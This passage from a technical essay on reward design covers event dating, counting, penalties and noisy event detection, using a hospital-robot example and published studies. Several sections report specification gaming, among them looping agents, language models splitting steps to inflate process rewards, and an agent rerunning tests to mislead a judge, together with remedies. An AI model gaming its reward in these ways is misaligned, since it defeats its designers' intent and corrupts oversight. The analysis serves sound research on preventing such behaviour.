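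100 × 0.99^D < 10

which is true from D = 230 upwards. If the shortcut is worth 50, a delay of 69 steps is enough. Any delay that carries the death past the end of the episode makes even the smallest gain worthwhile. Training needs no malice to find such a policy, since it simply favours whatever raises the return.

Dating the event at the patient's death has one advantage. After giving the wrong medicine, the robot still has a reason to call a doctor, because preventing the death avoids the penalty. Delaying the death also reduces the penalty, from 36.6 if the patient dies after 100 steps to 13.4 if the patient dies after 200. The hospital presumably wants its patients to live longer, but it probably did not choose γ to reflect how much better a later death is.

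Dating at the act avoids the incentive to prefer slow harms, but it is harder to carry out. If being a killing is a delayed characteristic, the labelling function L can't apply the label *killing* at the first step, because its only input is that step. A hospital that trains the robot on recorded shifts could wait to see which patients die and then enter the penalty at the step of the act, but it would have to follow patients after the shift ends. Learning methods also usually credit an action only with the rewards that come after it, so a robot that called a doctor at the second step and saved the patient would get no credit for avoiding a penalty entered at the first.

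The hospital could instead enlarge the penalty to cancel the discount. A penalty of 273.2 at the death, 100 steps after the act, is worth 100 at the time of the act. But the machine would then have to keep track of the delay, and the penalty grows quickly, reaching about 15,200 after 500 steps. Enlarging the penalty also doesn't help if the episode ends before the death.

Bennett's example of the changing criminal charge suggests a compromise. The robot could lose 60 points for giving the wrong medicine and another 40 if the patient dies. A hospital that thinks of killing as a process might prefer to subtract 1 point at every step from the act until the death, but then the robot would lose fewer points if the patient died sooner.

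| Penalty | Death after 10 steps | Death after 100 steps | Death after 100 steps, episode ends at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at the act | 100 | 100 | 100, if the hospital later corrects the record |
| 100 at the death | 90.4 | 36.6 | 0 |
| 60 at the act and 40 at the death | 96.2 | 74.6 | 60 |
| 1 per step until the death | 9.6 | 63.4 | 39.5 |

With a penalty per step, the robot loses the least when the patient dies quickly. The divided penalty still favours slow deaths, but only the last 40 points depend on when the patient dies, and the robot still has a reason to get help. However, the robot loses 60 points even when the wrong medicine turns out to be harmless, which a hospital may be happy to accept.

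### Boundaries found and boundaries drawn

The killing is hard to date because the death came long after the act. But even an event that lasts a few seconds can lack an obvious beginning or end. Smith and Varzi (1997), in *Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries*, distinguish boundaries that exist in the world from boundaries that people draw. A *bona fide* boundary, like the surface of the moon, follows a physical gap or a difference in quality. A *fiat* boundary, like the equator or the border of Wyoming, exists because of a human decision or way of thinking. Some things have both, such as the North Sea, which has natural shores but meets the Atlantic at a line people drew.

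Smith and Varzi's examples of natural and drawn boundaries are mostly spatial, but Varzi applies the distinction to time. Natural boundaries include the moment when a cooling liquid begins to solidify and the moment when a projectile reaches its greatest height. Drawn boundaries include the end of the fourth minute of a talk and the moment when the projectile crosses from Austria into Italy. Varzi thinks most events, including the Renaissance and the Second World War, have at least one drawn boundary.

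A boundary that people draw can be precise. The moment when the clock reaches 17:00 is exact, even though it matches no change in the hospital. According to Varzi, an event like the industrial revolution has unclear limits because people haven't drawn them accurately enough. The choice of where to draw a boundary also isn't always arbitrary. Smith and Varzi point out that topography, economics and military strategy provide good reasons for drawing a border in one place instead of another.

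For the robot's delivery, the tray's contact with the desk looks like a natural boundary, though Smith and Varzi would disagree, strictly speaking, because the surfaces of two bodies never truly meet. At the level of particles, there are only complicated facts about what is close to what, and "contact" is a line we draw through them. Still, the load on the robot's arm drops sharply when the desk takes the weight, and a sensor can time that drop to a fraction of a second. The moment when a nurse becomes responsible for the medicine is a boundary that people draw, and no sensor can detect it until the hospital says what responsibility involves. A designer will be tempted to use the moment of contact because it is easy to detect, even though the hospital may care much more about when the nurse becomes responsible.

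If the robot is carrying the tray up to some instant and has delivered it from then on, which of the two periods contains that instant? Smith and Varzi ask a similar question about space, whether the equator belongs to the northern or the southern hemisphere. They answer that each hemisphere has its own equator and that the two coincide. Applied to time, this would mean that the carrying has a last instant and the delivered state has a first, both at the same moment.

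A reward machine avoids the puzzle about instants because it works in steps, but it still has to place the boundary somewhere. L compares the state before a step with the state after it, so the change happens inside the step. Suppose one step runs from 16:55 to 17:05. A tray that touches the desk at 16:58 meets a 17:00 deadline by the hospital's clock, but it is late if the reward function dates events by the end of the step. Shorter steps reduce the error, but they also change the effect of the discount unless the designer adjusts γ. Suppose a penalty of 100 comes 100 minutes after the act and γ = 0.99. With one-minute steps, the penalty is 100 steps away and is discounted to 36.6. With ten-minute steps, it is ten steps away and is discounted to 90.4.

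### Three accounts of a vague boundary

Suppose the wrong medicine makes a patient ill gradually. The patient is slightly queasy at 14:40, pale at 15:10 and vomiting at 15:30. The objective penalizes the robot when an illness begins. Philosophers disagree about why we can't say exactly when the illness began, and their accounts imply different advice for the objective's designer.

On Williamson and Sorensen's view of vague words, a person who became ill did so at a definite moment, though we don't know which. A designer who believes this should assign probabilities to the possible times of onset, as with any other unknown quantity. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the onset is equally likely to be at step 1 or step 101. A penalty of 100 at onset then has an expected value, discounted to step 1, of (100 + 36.6)/2 = 68.3. Better sensors might narrow the range of possible times, but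 they could not identify the exact boundary if it is unknowable.

Another possibility is that the illness itself has a blurred beginning. Varzi attributes a similar view about mountains to Michael Tye and Terence Parsons, who think that no line in reality divides the matter of Mount Everest from the matter around it. A designer who took this view of illness might want a detector that outputs degrees, so that the penalty grows from nothing at 14:40 to its full size at 15:30. This is often sensible engineering, because a small error in timing then has only a small effect on the reward. But it doesn't remove precise boundaries, since the designer still has to choose exactly when the penalty starts and stops growing, and the shape of the curve in between.

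Varzi rejects both accounts and thinks that only our words are vague, as with the phrase "my talk". *Event Location and Vagueness* (Borghini and Varzi, 2006) combines this view with *supervaluation*, the rule that a vague statement is true if and only if it is true on every admissible way of making its words precise. "The patient fell ill between 14:30 and 15:40" can be true, because it is true on every admissible reading. "The patient fell ill before 15:00" is true on some readings and false on others, so it is indeterminate.

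Under supervaluation, it is true that the robot should receive the penalty of 100 exactly once, because the illness begins at exactly one step on every admissible reading. But that step differs between readings, so there is no step at which it is true that the robot should lose 100. A reward machine has to subtract the 100 at a particular step, so somebody has to choose a reading, for example that an illness begins when the patient first vomits or when their temperature first passes 38 degrees. Until somebody does, the designer can rely on whatever is true on every admissible reading, but a separate rule is needed because the robot may have to act before the choice is made.

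Making the words precise may not be enough. Borghini and Varzi worry that event names are vague in a way that names of objects are not. Suppose we specify exactly who Brutus is, who Caesar is and which pairs of people count as stabber and stabbed. We still haven't said where "Brutus's stabbing of Caesar" begins and ends, or whether it included Brutus's left ear. They propose locating an event wherever its participants are, and letting a precise definition of "stabbed" specify the participants, down to the relevant parts of their bodies. They largely leave time aside, suggesting that the verb might settle that too. The hospital can run into the same difficulty, since a definition that sorts every patient correctly into "fell ill" and "did not fall ill" by the end of the day could still give no date for any illness.

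I find no decisive argument for any of these accounts. Silver notes that someone who believes in hidden boundaries could adopt his view of killing by replacing "indeterminate" with "unknowable".

### How people mark boundaries

The choice between the accounts matters most when people label examples for an event detector, because it affects what to do when their labels differ. Psychologists study how people divide events by showing them a film and asking them to press a button whenever one meaningful event ends and another begins. Viewers often press at similar but not identical moments. The moments they choose also depend on how finely they divide the action. Making breakfast is one event, but it contains smaller ones, such as cracking the eggs and setting the table. An annotator told to "mark each event" has to guess which level the designer wants.

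According to Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues' Event Segmentation Theory, people constantly predict what will happen next and perceive a new event when their predictions suddenly get worse. If so, event boundaries depend partly on what the viewer knows. A nurse who has watched the robot unload trays for months might mark fewer boundaries than someone who has never seen it.

Event boundaries also affect memory. People tend to remember the time between two things as longer if a boundary separates them, and they are worse at remembering which came first. This is a problem for a hospital that relies on incident reports, because it may need to know whether a patient fell before or after the robot left the room.

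For video, annotators mark the start and end of each event, and researchers often compare two annotations by their *intersection over union*, the time that both people marked divided by the time that at least one of them marked. Suppose one annotator marks a delivery from 16:57:50, when the robot stops at the desk, to 16:58:00, when the tray touches it. Another starts at 16:57:55, when the arm moves, and ends at 16:58:10, when the arm withdraws. They share 5 seconds out of 20, so their score is 25%. If they had marked the robot's ten-minute journey with the same differences at the start and end, the score would be about 98%. A difference of a few seconds can therefore produce a low score when the event is short, and annotations of a long event can score high even if they disagree by enough to change a reward.

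Averaging the labels is reasonable if all the annotators are trying to mark the same moment and miss it slightly, but it can go badly wrong if they interpret the event differently. Suppose half of them end the delivery when the robot sets the tray down at 16:58, and half when the nurse picks it up at 17:03. A detector that learns the average will date the delivery to 17:00:30, when the tray is untouched on the desk. Adding annotators would only increase the detector's confidence in that time. The hospital would do better to tell annotators which moment to mark.

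## Counting events and paying for each one

Once a hospital has settled what a delivery is and when it ends, it can count deliveries and give the robot a reward of 10 for each. Suppose the ward needs three medicines. Ignoring the discount, the robot can earn 30 by bringing them. But if nothing stops it from taking a box of tablets back to the pharmacy and bringing it to the ward again, it can earn 200 by delivering the same box twenty times. Each trip may fit the hospital's definition of a delivery. Rewarding each occurrence of an event gives an agent a reason to produce more occurrences, and the useful ones are often not the easiest to produce.

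### Bicycle, ball and boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal and did not penalize it for moving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back. The agent earned a reward for approaching the goal on every lap and lost nothing for riding back.

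Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe a similar case in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. David Andre and Astro Teller had told them about a robot they were training to play soccer. Possession matters in soccer, so Andre and Teller rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

Some invented numbers show how strong the attraction is. Let γ = 0.99, and suppose that a touch is worth 1 and a goal is worth 10. An agent that touches the ball every second step, starting at once and continuing for ever, has a return of

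1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

An agent that ignores the touches and scores after 20 steps has a return of 10 × 0.99^20 ≈ 8.2. The vibrating agent passes that total with its ninth touch, 16 steps in. Even scoring every 20 steps forever would return only 44.9.

Making a touch worth less helps, but the right value depends on things the designer may not know. In this example, one goal beats endless touching only if a touch is worth less than about 0.16. If scoring takes 100 steps, the limit is about 0.07. If scoring takes 20 steps but γ is 0.999, the limit is about 0.02, because a small repeatable reward is worth more to an agent that gives more weight to the future.

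The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

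When a target reappears, the game counts hitting it again as a new event. If the game had awarded points only once for each target, the agent would have had no reason to stay in the lagoon after the first lap.

All three agents could easily repeat the rewarded event because something restored the conditions for it. The ball stayed within reach, the game replaced its targets, and the bicycle could turn round without penalty. A designer can look for such resets before training begins.

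### Paying for net progress

Randløv and Alstrøm's extra reward is an example of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards during training to guide an agent towards a goal that it would otherwise seldom reach. Ng and colleagues found a way to add such rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number, usually higher for states nearer the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

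F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, when γ is 1, the formula gives each move a reward equal to the change in Φ. A retreat therefore loses exactly what the approach gained, and the circling bicycle's rewards from the formula add up to zero over each lap. With discounting, the potential of s′ appears twice in the return, as a gain on the move into s′ and as a loss on the move out, one step later. The loss carries one more factor of γ than the gain, so the formula multiplies the gain by γ to make the two cancel.

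Over a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum telescopes. Without discounting, the extra rewards along any path that returns to its starting state total 0. With discounting and a bounded Φ, the first term on the right shrinks towards 0 as the path gets longer, so over an endless run the extra rewards total −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

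A loop can still earn extra reward at every step, but this gives it no advantage in the long run. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and Φ is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. An agent that stands still at the start earns an extra 0.1 at every step, which adds up to 10 after discounting if it stays there forever. An agent that goes to the goal and stays there also collects a discounted total of 10. The extra reward gives the agent no reason to prefer either, so its choice depends only on the original reward.

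Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, works through an undiscounted example in which a bicycle receives −1 for every move and 100 for reaching the goal. Adding 3 for each move towards the goal makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever. Klassen then gives the successive positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward is still worth 2, but a step back is now worth −4, so going forward and back loses 2, as it did without the added reward.

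The *policy-invariance theorem* states the general result. If F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it, and vice versa. The proof compares the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, which textbooks write as Q*(s, a). Adding F changes this value to

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term depends on the state but not on the action, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Klassen notes that the same subtraction holds for any policy, so shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies. Ng and colleagues prove a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a bad policy optimal in some environment unless the designer knows more about it.

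The leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) rewards an agent for being in a high-potential state when the episode ends. The usual remedy is to set Φ to 0 at that point.

Potentials can also reward events. In one task Klassen describes, an agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The state records how many flags the agent has collected, and the potential rises by a fixed amount with each one. Because the agent can't uncollect a flag, it can't earn the same rise twice.

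### When the event itself is the goal

The theorem shows that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, even if that reward is mistaken. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents CoastRunners as a case of badly designed shaping, where a reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy. But by OpenAI's account, the points for targets were the game's own score, and the game did not directly reward progress around the course. The original reward was therefore already the wrong one, and adding a potential-based term to it would have left circling in the lagoon as attractive as before. The researchers needed to reward a different event, finishing the race.

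The hospital can't use that solution, because deliveries are its goal. It also can't replace the reward for each delivery with a potential. Suppose it drops the original reward, sets Φ to 10 times the number of medicines on the ward, and resets Φ to 0 at the end of the shift. By the theorem, the robot's optimal policies are then the same as if every reward were 0, so every policy is optimal, including staying in the cupboard.

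If the hospital doesn't change Φ at the end, the undiscounted return is 10 for each medicine the ward has gained over the shift. The robot then gains nothing by carrying the same box back and forth, since it loses 10 each time it takes the box away. But the hospital is now rewarding a state instead of an event, so the robot also loses 10 whenever a patient swallows a medicine.

An identity criterion works better here. The hospital could count two arrivals as the same delivery if and only if they fill the same dose on the same prescription, and reward the robot once for each dose. The robot then needs one bit of memory per dose, and the number of doses prescribed limits its total reward. If a patient needs the same drug again at 20:00, the prescription lists another dose, so the rule doesn't discourage real repeats. The rule fails if the robot can add doses to the prescription, because the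 prescription now determines how many deliveries count.

### Language models paid by the step

Developers who train language models face the same problem when they reward a model for each step. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, whereas an *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. Step scores give the model more to learn from than a single score at the end, but they are added together, so a model can earn more by splitting its solution into more steps.

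Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, rewarding both correct answers and individual steps. One problem asked for the tenth term of a sequence. The model began with relevant steps that scored above 0.9, then produced steps of a single word or symbol. Most of these scored 0.1 or 0.2, but there were so many that the return reached 146, while the reward for a correct answer was 5. The model's accuracy on MATH, a standard set of test problems, fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Rewarding only correct answers raised it from 24.9% to 30.6%.

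Two changes to the step rewards repaired the training. In *Clip*, Gao and colleagues subtract a threshold from each step's score and keep the result only if it is negative, so only steps that score below the threshold affect the total. In *Delta*, they subtract the next step's score from each step's score, with an adjustment at the end. These rewards telescope, so they sum to the first step's score however many steps follow. Using both changes raised accuracy to 31.4%. Delta telescopes like potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee, because the first step's score can still differ between solutions. A fixed penalty for each step was less reliable. In tests on artificial solutions, a repetitive solution could still get a higher return than the correct one.

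Rewarding a model for the *fraction* of its steps that are correct can still encourage it to add steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, based 40% of a 7-billion-parameter model's reward on that fraction. The model broke simple arithmetic into more and more steps, and a problem that it solved in 19 steps early in training later took 39. Extra steps dilute mistakes, since one wrong step in 19 leaves 94.7% correct, while one in 39 leaves 97.4%. When another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model instead learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

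*Stop Summation* (2025) also found errors in both directions. Adding up the step scores produced a model that kept thinking about problems without solving them. Comparing each step's score with the average step score in other answers penalized longer solutions and produced answers with one enormous step.

The soccer robot at least had to touch the ball to raise its count, whereas these language models set where one step ends and the next begins, so they can change the count without changing the reasoning. In Smith and Varzi's terms, a step has a drawn boundary, and here the agent that draws the boundary also receives the reward. Any reward formula that depends on the number of steps therefore gives the model a reason to draw the boundaries differently.

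A model can also repeat itself outright. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques by rewarding it for matching human critiques. At first the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, and the model wrote far too many critiques. The developers switched to a measure that also accounts for critiques with no human match. After longer training, the model produced identical critiques repeatedly, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The developers then instructed the judge that compares the critiques to check first for repeated arguments, in effect giving it a criterion for when two arguments are the same.

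Rewards for using tools, such as a search engine, cause similar problems. In *OpenReward* (2025), a model that evaluates long answers earns a reward for using tools only if its final judgement is correct. It searched too much without that condition, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales the reward down when a model makes more calls than expected, but this requires knowing the right number in advance. Repetition can also occur when calls aren't rewarded individually. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) reports agents that overused one tool or one call template, although their rewards depended on the format of the calls and the correctness of the answers.

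Some developers now design for the problem from the start. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) reward a software agent for completing stages of its work, some of which are judged by a language model. They warn that an agent which is supposed to make repeated attempts at a fix may learn to mislead the judge by rerunning the same test command several times, though they don't measure how often this happens. To discourage it, they penalize consecutive repetitions and commands that do nothing, and they never add reward for a tool call, so the agent can't gain reward just by making more calls.

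Rewarding a model for countable features of its output doesn't always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audits a model that earned 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On 1,319 school math problems, it wrote about six lines on average. Its correct answers had more lines than its incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a larger share of lines containing arithmetic, which is good evidence against simple padding. But lines after the third earned nothing extra, so the audit can't show what the model would have done if every line had earned points.

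### Charging by the step or by the incident

Penalties reverse the incentive. An agent that loses points for each event benefits from a lower count, which it can achieve by behaving better or by making what happens count as fewer events.

Suppose the hospital robot scrapes against a patient's bed for five steps, and the hospital thinks the penalty for such a collision should be 100 points. It could subtract 20 for each step of contact or 100 once, when contact begins. Ignoring discounting, the total is the same. But suppose that after the first step the robot can either back off or push on for four more steps to make a delivery worth 10 points that it would otherwise miss. With the per-step penalty, the robot would lose another 80 points by pushing on, so it backs off. With the one-time penalty, it has already lost the 100 points and would lose nothing more by pushing on, so it would keep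 scraping the bed for a gain of even 1 point.

A penalty per incident can also discourage a robot from breaking contact. If it backs off and touches the bed again a moment later, it incurs another penalty of 100. In a narrow corridor where it is likely to touch the bed again, the policy with the lowest total penalty may be to stay pressed against the bed.

Penalizing each time step of contact has its own faults. A hard knock that lasts one step gets a penalty of 20, while a gentle lean that lasts five gets 100, so a robot under time pressure does better to hit the bed and bounce off. Five separate one-step knocks get the same penalty as one continuous five-step scrape. Halving the step length also doubles the penalty for the same contact, unless the designer halves the penalty per step.

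A combined charge, such as 40 when contact begins and 12 for every step that it lasts, avoids the worst of both.

| What the robot does | 20 per step | 100 per incident | 40 per incident and 12 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the bed for one step and backs off | 20 | 100 | 52 |
| Pushes on for five steps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Touches the bed five times, for one step each | 100 | 500 | 260 |
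| Stays pressed against the bed for 50 steps | 1,000 | 100 | 640 |

With the combined penalty, continuing after the first step brings a further penalty of 48, so the robot still backs off rather than make a delivery worth 10. Touching the bed again brings a penalty of 52, which gives the robot a reason to move well clear of it.

Any penalty per incident needs a rule for when one incident ends and another begins. Insurers argue over the same question when a policy has a limit for each occurrence. Without such a rule, a flickering contact sensor can cause one collision to be counted as several. But if the hospital merges all contacts less than ten steps apart, a robot that taps the bed every nine steps all afternoon is penalized for only one incident. The timing of the penalty matters too. If the hospital subtracts the 100 at the end of the incident instead of the beginning, the robot gains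 by keeping the contact going until the shift is over.

Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 for research on safe reinforcement learning. A robot has to reach goals or move objects while avoiding hazards, and the environment reports a cost at each step, separately from the reward. By default, the cost is 1 if the robot does something unsafe in that step and 0 otherwise. Two violations in the same step therefore count as one, much as a single *harm* label covers two patients whom the hospital robot knocks over at once. Safety-Gymnasium, a more recent successor, also reports a cost at each step.

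Researchers commonly use these benchmarks to train an agent to maximize its return while keeping its average total cost below a limit. OpenAI's own experiments used a limit of 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps. A five-step collision uses a fifth of that limit, as do five separate one-step collisions. While the agent's average cost is under the limit, another step of contact brings no penalty, so even a cost for each step gives it no reason to back off.

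If the same limit of 25 applied to incidents, it would allow 25 collisions of any length. A robot that drives through one hazard for 25 steps can have the same total cost as one that hits 25 different objects. A hospital choosing between them would need a separate count of how many times contact began.

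## Detecting that an event has happened

Safety Gym can report every unsafe step because the simulator stores the position of every object. A hospital has no such record, so a robot's reward machine there relies on an event detector, such as a pressure pad on the ward desk. One wrong label from the detector can change the reward for later steps.

In the short shift, the robot delivers two medicines on time for a return of 14.0. If the pad fails to detect the first tray, the machine gives no reward and stays in "loaded". Fetching the second medicine then doesn't change the machine's state, the second delivery earns its usual reward, and the return is 5.9. A false *pharmacy* label has no effect while the robot is carrying a medicine. But if it comes just after a delivery, with the robot still at the desk, it moves the machine back to "loaded", and the next *ward* label triggers a reward of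 10 for a medicine that doesn't exist.

### A decision problem with a hidden state

Li and colleagues built a general framework for detection errors like those of their mining robot, which can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The agent detects events with an *abstraction model* M, because it can't consult the true labelling function L. M takes the history of the agent's observations and actions and estimates something relevant to the task, such as the probability that a cell holds gold. The agent receives the true rewards during training, but after deployment it has only its observations and M.

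Li and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent's observations may not reveal the state. The state is a pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the reward machine. If the agent takes action a, the probability of moving to (s′, u′) is

Pr(s′ | s, a) × 1[δ(u, L(s, a, s′)) = u′]

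Here δ gives the machine's next state, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The environment's transition probabilities are unchanged, and the machine's transitions are deterministic. The two problems are equivalent in the sense that every policy for one has a counterpart for the other that acts identically after the same history and has the same expected return.

The detector M doesn't appear in the POMDP. The agent could calculate M's output from its own history, so replacing M with another detector never changes which behaviour is optimal. A good detector only makes that behaviour easier to learn.

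Li and colleagues also ask whether seeing L's labels would help the agent. If the agent can observe the whole state of the environment, the labels don't help, because they are a function of what it has already seen. Otherwise they may help a great deal. In their example, an agent is in one of two states that look the same, and a different action earns the reward in each. Without labels the agent can only guess, but after seeing a single label it knows which state it is in for the rest of the episode.

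### Three ways to track progress

Standard methods for POMDPs can learn slowly because they don't use the structure of the reward machine. Li and colleagues therefore give the policy an estimate of the machine's current state and compare three ways of producing it.

The *Naive* method treats M's best guess about the labels as correct and moves the machine accordingly. In the mining task, the robot has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot. The robot assigns a 0.6 probability of gold to a cell that contains pyrite. The Naive method rounds this up to 1, so after one dig there the robot assigns probability 1 to having gold.

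*Independent Belief Updating* (IBU) keeps a probability for each state of the machine. Writing bₜ(u) for the probability of state u at step t, and M(hₜ)(σ) for the probability that M gives to the set of labels σ after the history hₜ, the update is

bₜ(u) = Σ_σ Σ_u′ 1[δ(u′, σ) = u] · bₜ₋₁(u′) · M(hₜ)(σ)

The formula sums over every combination of a previous state u′ and a set of labels σ that would have brought the machine to u. It also treats each output of M as evidence independent of the earlier outputs.

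Suppose the robot digs in a cell that it thinks has a 0.3 chance of holding gold. By the formula, each dig multiplies the probability of still having no gold by 0.7, so after k digs the robot's probability of having gold is 1 − 0.7^k.

| Digs in the same cell | Belief under IBU | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Digging again in the same cell doesn't raise the chance of finding gold, because the first dig finds any gold that is there. IBU's mistake can reverse the ranking of two plans. If the two estimates are sound and independent, digging once in the 0.3 cell and once in the 0.6 cell gives a 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72 chance of gold. IBU prefers five digs in the 0.3 cell, which give only a 0.3 chance.

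*Temporal Dependency Modelling* (TDM) avoids this by having M estimate the machine's state directly from the whole history. A recurrent neural network can learn from examples that a second dig in the same place adds nothing.

Li and colleagues call a method *consistent* if it would produce the correct probabilities given the best possible M. All three methods are consistent when the agent can observe the whole environment, but only TDM is consistent in general. The Naive method can't express a probability of one half. IBU can, but it can't always lower that probability later. Suppose an event is equally likely to have happened or not, and the next observation proves it hasn't. If the machine has no transition out of the state that records the event, IBU's probability for that state stays at one half or more.

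### What the agents learned to do

Li and colleagues trained agents in the mining task and in two small grid worlds. In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package, then drives home, where it receives a penalty if it ran a red light. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. In Kitchen, a cleaning agent must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one in three chance of being done at the start, but the agent can't see which ones are done until it enters the kitchen.

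| Task | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Digs up pyrite at the 0.6 cell and leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |

The cleaning agent makes the same mistake as the miner. After t steps outside the kitchen, IBU assigns probability 1 − (2/3)^t to a given chore being done. After ten steps, this is 0.98 for each chore and about 0.95 for all three, while the correct probabilities are 1/3 and 1/27. Because the agent believes the kitchen is already clean, it has no reason to go in and clean it.

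The Naive agent cleans the kitchen even though its belief is also inaccurate. It rounds each one-in-three chance down to zero, so it treats nothing as done and goes in to look. The same rounding is dangerous in Traffic Light, where the light is red less than half the time, so an agent that can't see it treats every rule as unbroken. Good behaviour in one task is therefore weak evidence that a detector tracks events correctly.

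TDM learned almost as quickly, and did almost as well, as an agent with access to L. But in the two grid worlds, its network trained on 2,000 episodes labelled with the reward machine's true state, and the network was specific to that reward machine. A hospital would need someone to record what really happened on many shifts, and perhaps to start again when the objective changes.

In a fourth task, a simulated robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour. All three methods produced good policies, but only TDM tracked the machine's state accurately on a separate set of random runs. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents made up for poor tracking by driving closer to the pillar, because the detectors' outputs were least certain near the distance at which a pillar counts as reached. A hospital robot could similarly push the tray to the middle of the pressure pad.

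### Learning the machine from noisy labels

So far the designer has written the reward machine, and only the labels are uncertain. Parac and colleagues, in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, have the agent learn the machine as well. Their method, Prob-IRM, starts by turning sensor readings into probabilities with Bayes' rule. In one example, a sensor detects a coffee machine with 99% accuracy whether or not one is present, and 2 of the 108 cells in an office contain one. When the sensor fires, the probability of a coffee machine is

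(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

Even an accurate sensor can be wrong about a third of the time when it reports a rare event. Injuries on a ward are also rare, so most alarms from a harm detector with 99% accuracy could be false.

For each episode, Prob-IRM then samples ten possible label sequences from the probabilities. A logic-based learning program searches for a small reward machine that explains most of these sequences, and it can leave unlikely ones unexplained for a penalty. If the machine's predicted episode outcomes differ too much from the actual ones, the program searches again.

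In simulated errands around an office and a continuous world of moving balls, Prob-IRM generally performed nearly as well as agents given a correct handwritten machine, at sensor confidence levels down to 80%. A learning method that assumed the labels were correct did well in most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. When the task was to visit a sequence of places at 80% confidence, Prob-IRM performed well with up to three places, but its performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five, because error-free examples of success became too rare.

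Prob-IRM also updates its beliefs by IBU. If the robot stands still beside the coffee machine while the sensor keeps firing, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 after one step to 0.96 after three. This matters more here than in the mining task because Prob-IRM calculates the training reward from the belief itself. With a perfect sensor at the office, the reward for arriving there would roughly equal that belief, so the robot would earn more by waiting at the coffee machine first. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the overestimate but saw little practical effect in their experiments.

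The method requires certainty only about whether an episode has ended and whether it ended in success. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. The learned machine can then recover the steps that lead to success, but the supervisor decides what counts as success. The machine can also miss a step. If the robot can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine, the smallest machine that fits the data rewards reaching the office and leaves out the coffee step.

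### Models and programs as judges of success

Developers increasingly use *vision-language models*, which take both images and text, to decide whether a task succeeded. Li and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a detector in Traffic Light, asking it for the colour of a cell in a drawn grid, and it did nearly as well as a model trained for the purpose. Judging real robots is harder. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average *balanced accuracy* of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The test left out the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may do better.

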